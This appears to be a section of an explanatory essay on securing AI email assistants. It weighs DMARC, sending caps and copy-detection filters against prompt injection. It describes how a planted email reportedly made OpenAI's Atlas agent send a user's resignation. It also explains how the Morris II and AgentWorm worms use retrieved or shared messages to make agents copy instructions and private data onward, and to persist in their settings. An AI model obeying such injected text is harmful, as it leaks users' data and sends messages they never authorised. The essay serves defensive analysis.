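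According to the current version, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain for that message. DMARC doesn't authenticate people, examine what a message says, or deal with domains that look similar to a real one.

| Email that appears to come from Dana | Usual DMARC result | Who decided to send it? |
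|---|---|---|
| Dana writes from her firm's account | Pass | Dana |
| A stranger forges her firm's domain | Fail | The stranger |
| Eve writes from a similar domain that she registered | Pass | Eve |
| Dana's hijacked assistant writes from her account | Pass | Whoever wrote the injected text |

These are the usual results when each domain has set up DMARC correctly. Herr and Levine note that genuine messages sometimes fail too.

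Dana's firm gave the assistant access to her account, and the firm's own server sends and signs its messages, so a hijacked assistant doesn't need to forge anything. OpenAI found an example using an automated attacker it built to test Atlas. According to The Decoder, a user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made it send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The message would have come from the right account and gone to somebody the user knew. OpenAI said that after an update the agent noticed the attempt and asked the user what to do.

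OpenAI advises companies to give agents separate identities from employees. Companies could make DMARC slightly more informative by requiring assistants to send from their own subdomain. Priya could then have seen that software had sent the confirmation, though not whether Michelle wanted it. But many users want their assistant's replies to go out under their own name.

The sending company also has its own reason to check its assistants' mail. Mail providers can judge a domain's reputation by the messages that pass DMARC, so if hijacked assistants send junk that passes, the company's ordinary mail may have more trouble reaching people.

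### Morris II and mail from colleagues

A hijacked assistant's message may also go to someone whose own assistant will read it. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a program the researchers built that spread this way. They named it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988.

The target was an email assistant that stores old messages and retrieves the most relevant ones when it drafts a new one. The attacker's email goes into the store like any other. When the assistant later retrieves it, the hidden instructions make the model copy both the instructions and private details from other retrieved emails into the draft. Once the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores the instructions too, and the process can repeat.

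The researchers tested this with an assistant running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an early Google model, and 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the failed energy company whose mail became public. With 20 old emails in the model's context, about one in five replies contained both the copied instructions and some private data. In most settings, the instructions kept working in more than 90% of trials for about ten hops between mailboxes, before accumulated changes began to break them.

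Morris II sent private details to whomever the user was already writing to, and didn't choose its own recipients or send data back to its author. The researchers describe this as a way to embarrass people. A list of approved recipients wouldn't have stopped it, since every message went to its intended recipient. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the experiment showed such a worm could work, and that nobody has seen it on public email systems.

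*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later worm, tested against OpenClaw in an isolated network. A single message in a shared channel could make an agent write the attacker's instructions into its own settings, run them at every restart and pass them on to other agents. This worked in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, and the worm spread through as many as five agents in a row. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped it completely, but the controls that could have broken the cycle were off in every public configuration the researchers examined.

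A worm can put a stranger's instructions in a colleague's email, even when the colleague is honest and the address is real. Yet models tend to give email from colleagues extra trust. In *ClawSafety*, attacks in email that appeared to come from trusted colleagues succeeded in 60.5% of cases on average, compared with 38.4% for attacks in web pages. A message from the user's direct manager worked best for obtaining data. Limiting Email-Bot to mail from close friends, as Meta suggests, therefore protects it only while those friends' assistants are free of injected instructions.

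A cap on messages, which was useless for the quarterly figures, can do more against a worm. Suppose an infected assistant emails *m* new people a day, a share *q* of them have a vulnerable assistant, and somebody cleans up the infection after *d* days. If one email in five passes it on, the average number of new infections from each old one is

*R* = 0.2 × *m* × *q* × *d*.

The worm spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. With 20 emails a day, half the recipients vulnerable and two days before the clean-up, *R* is 4. A cap of four emails a day would lower it to 0.8. Noticing the infection within half a day would lower it to about 1 without any cap, which supports holding messages long enough to compare them. The one-in-five rate comes from a laboratory test of an old model, so these figures only illustrate how the measures trade off.

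### What the suspicion costs

Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that looks for text copied from a model's input to its output. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. At that rate, an assistant that sends 40 harmless emails a day would have about three of them stopped in a five-day week. If a company's assistants send 10,000 messages a day and one of them carries a worm, staff would see about 150 false alarms for each real one and would probably start approving everything. The filter also wouldn't catch Eve, whose theft doesn't require the assistant to copy her email.

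A delay matters very little for a reply written overnight, but a 15-minute hold makes an invitation to a meeting that starts in ten minutes arrive too late. Holding only messages to new addresses, or ones with attachments, would avoid delaying most correspondence. It would also let through a worm that spreads among people who already know each other.

OpenAI warns that controls which get in the way of legitimate work can push people toward tools with less oversight. If an office assistant keeps refusing to send messages, an employee might connect a private assistant to the same mailbox, and the company would then have no checks on what that assistant sends.

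Treating Dana's email as untrusted input need not change how Ana reads it. Suspicion of colleagues could do the most harm if people took it personally, and Ana shouldn't have to wonder whether Dana or a worm is asking each time Dana requests the tax total by month. The software only has to stop the email from authorising a message by itself. Ana can still believe Dana and tell the assistant to send the total, although this takes a moment that the assistant was supposed to save her.

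### Overlap with ordinary mail controls

Because criminals steal passwords, companies already scan outgoing mail for card numbers, limit how many messages an account can send and hold suspicious ones. These controls apply to every message from the account, whoever wrote it. Treating the assistant as an untrusted sender therefore adds no protection against bulk theft or leaks of obvious secrets, and it doesn't help a scanner distinguish the email to Dana from the email to Eve.

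Treating a hijacked assistant as an untrusted sender helps determine when to apply strict rules. A mail provider can detect a stolen account by signs such as a login from an unfamiliar country, but a hijacked assistant logs in as usual. The software that runs the assistant can instead record when outside text enters its context and tighten the rules from that point on. An assistant that works on internal reports in the morning and customer enquiries in the afternoon could then send messages freely until it reads the first enquiry.

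An inbox assistant constantly reads mail from strangers, so the strict rules would always apply to it. Treating it as an untrusted sender therefore means checking everything it sends, which a company with good mail controls already does.
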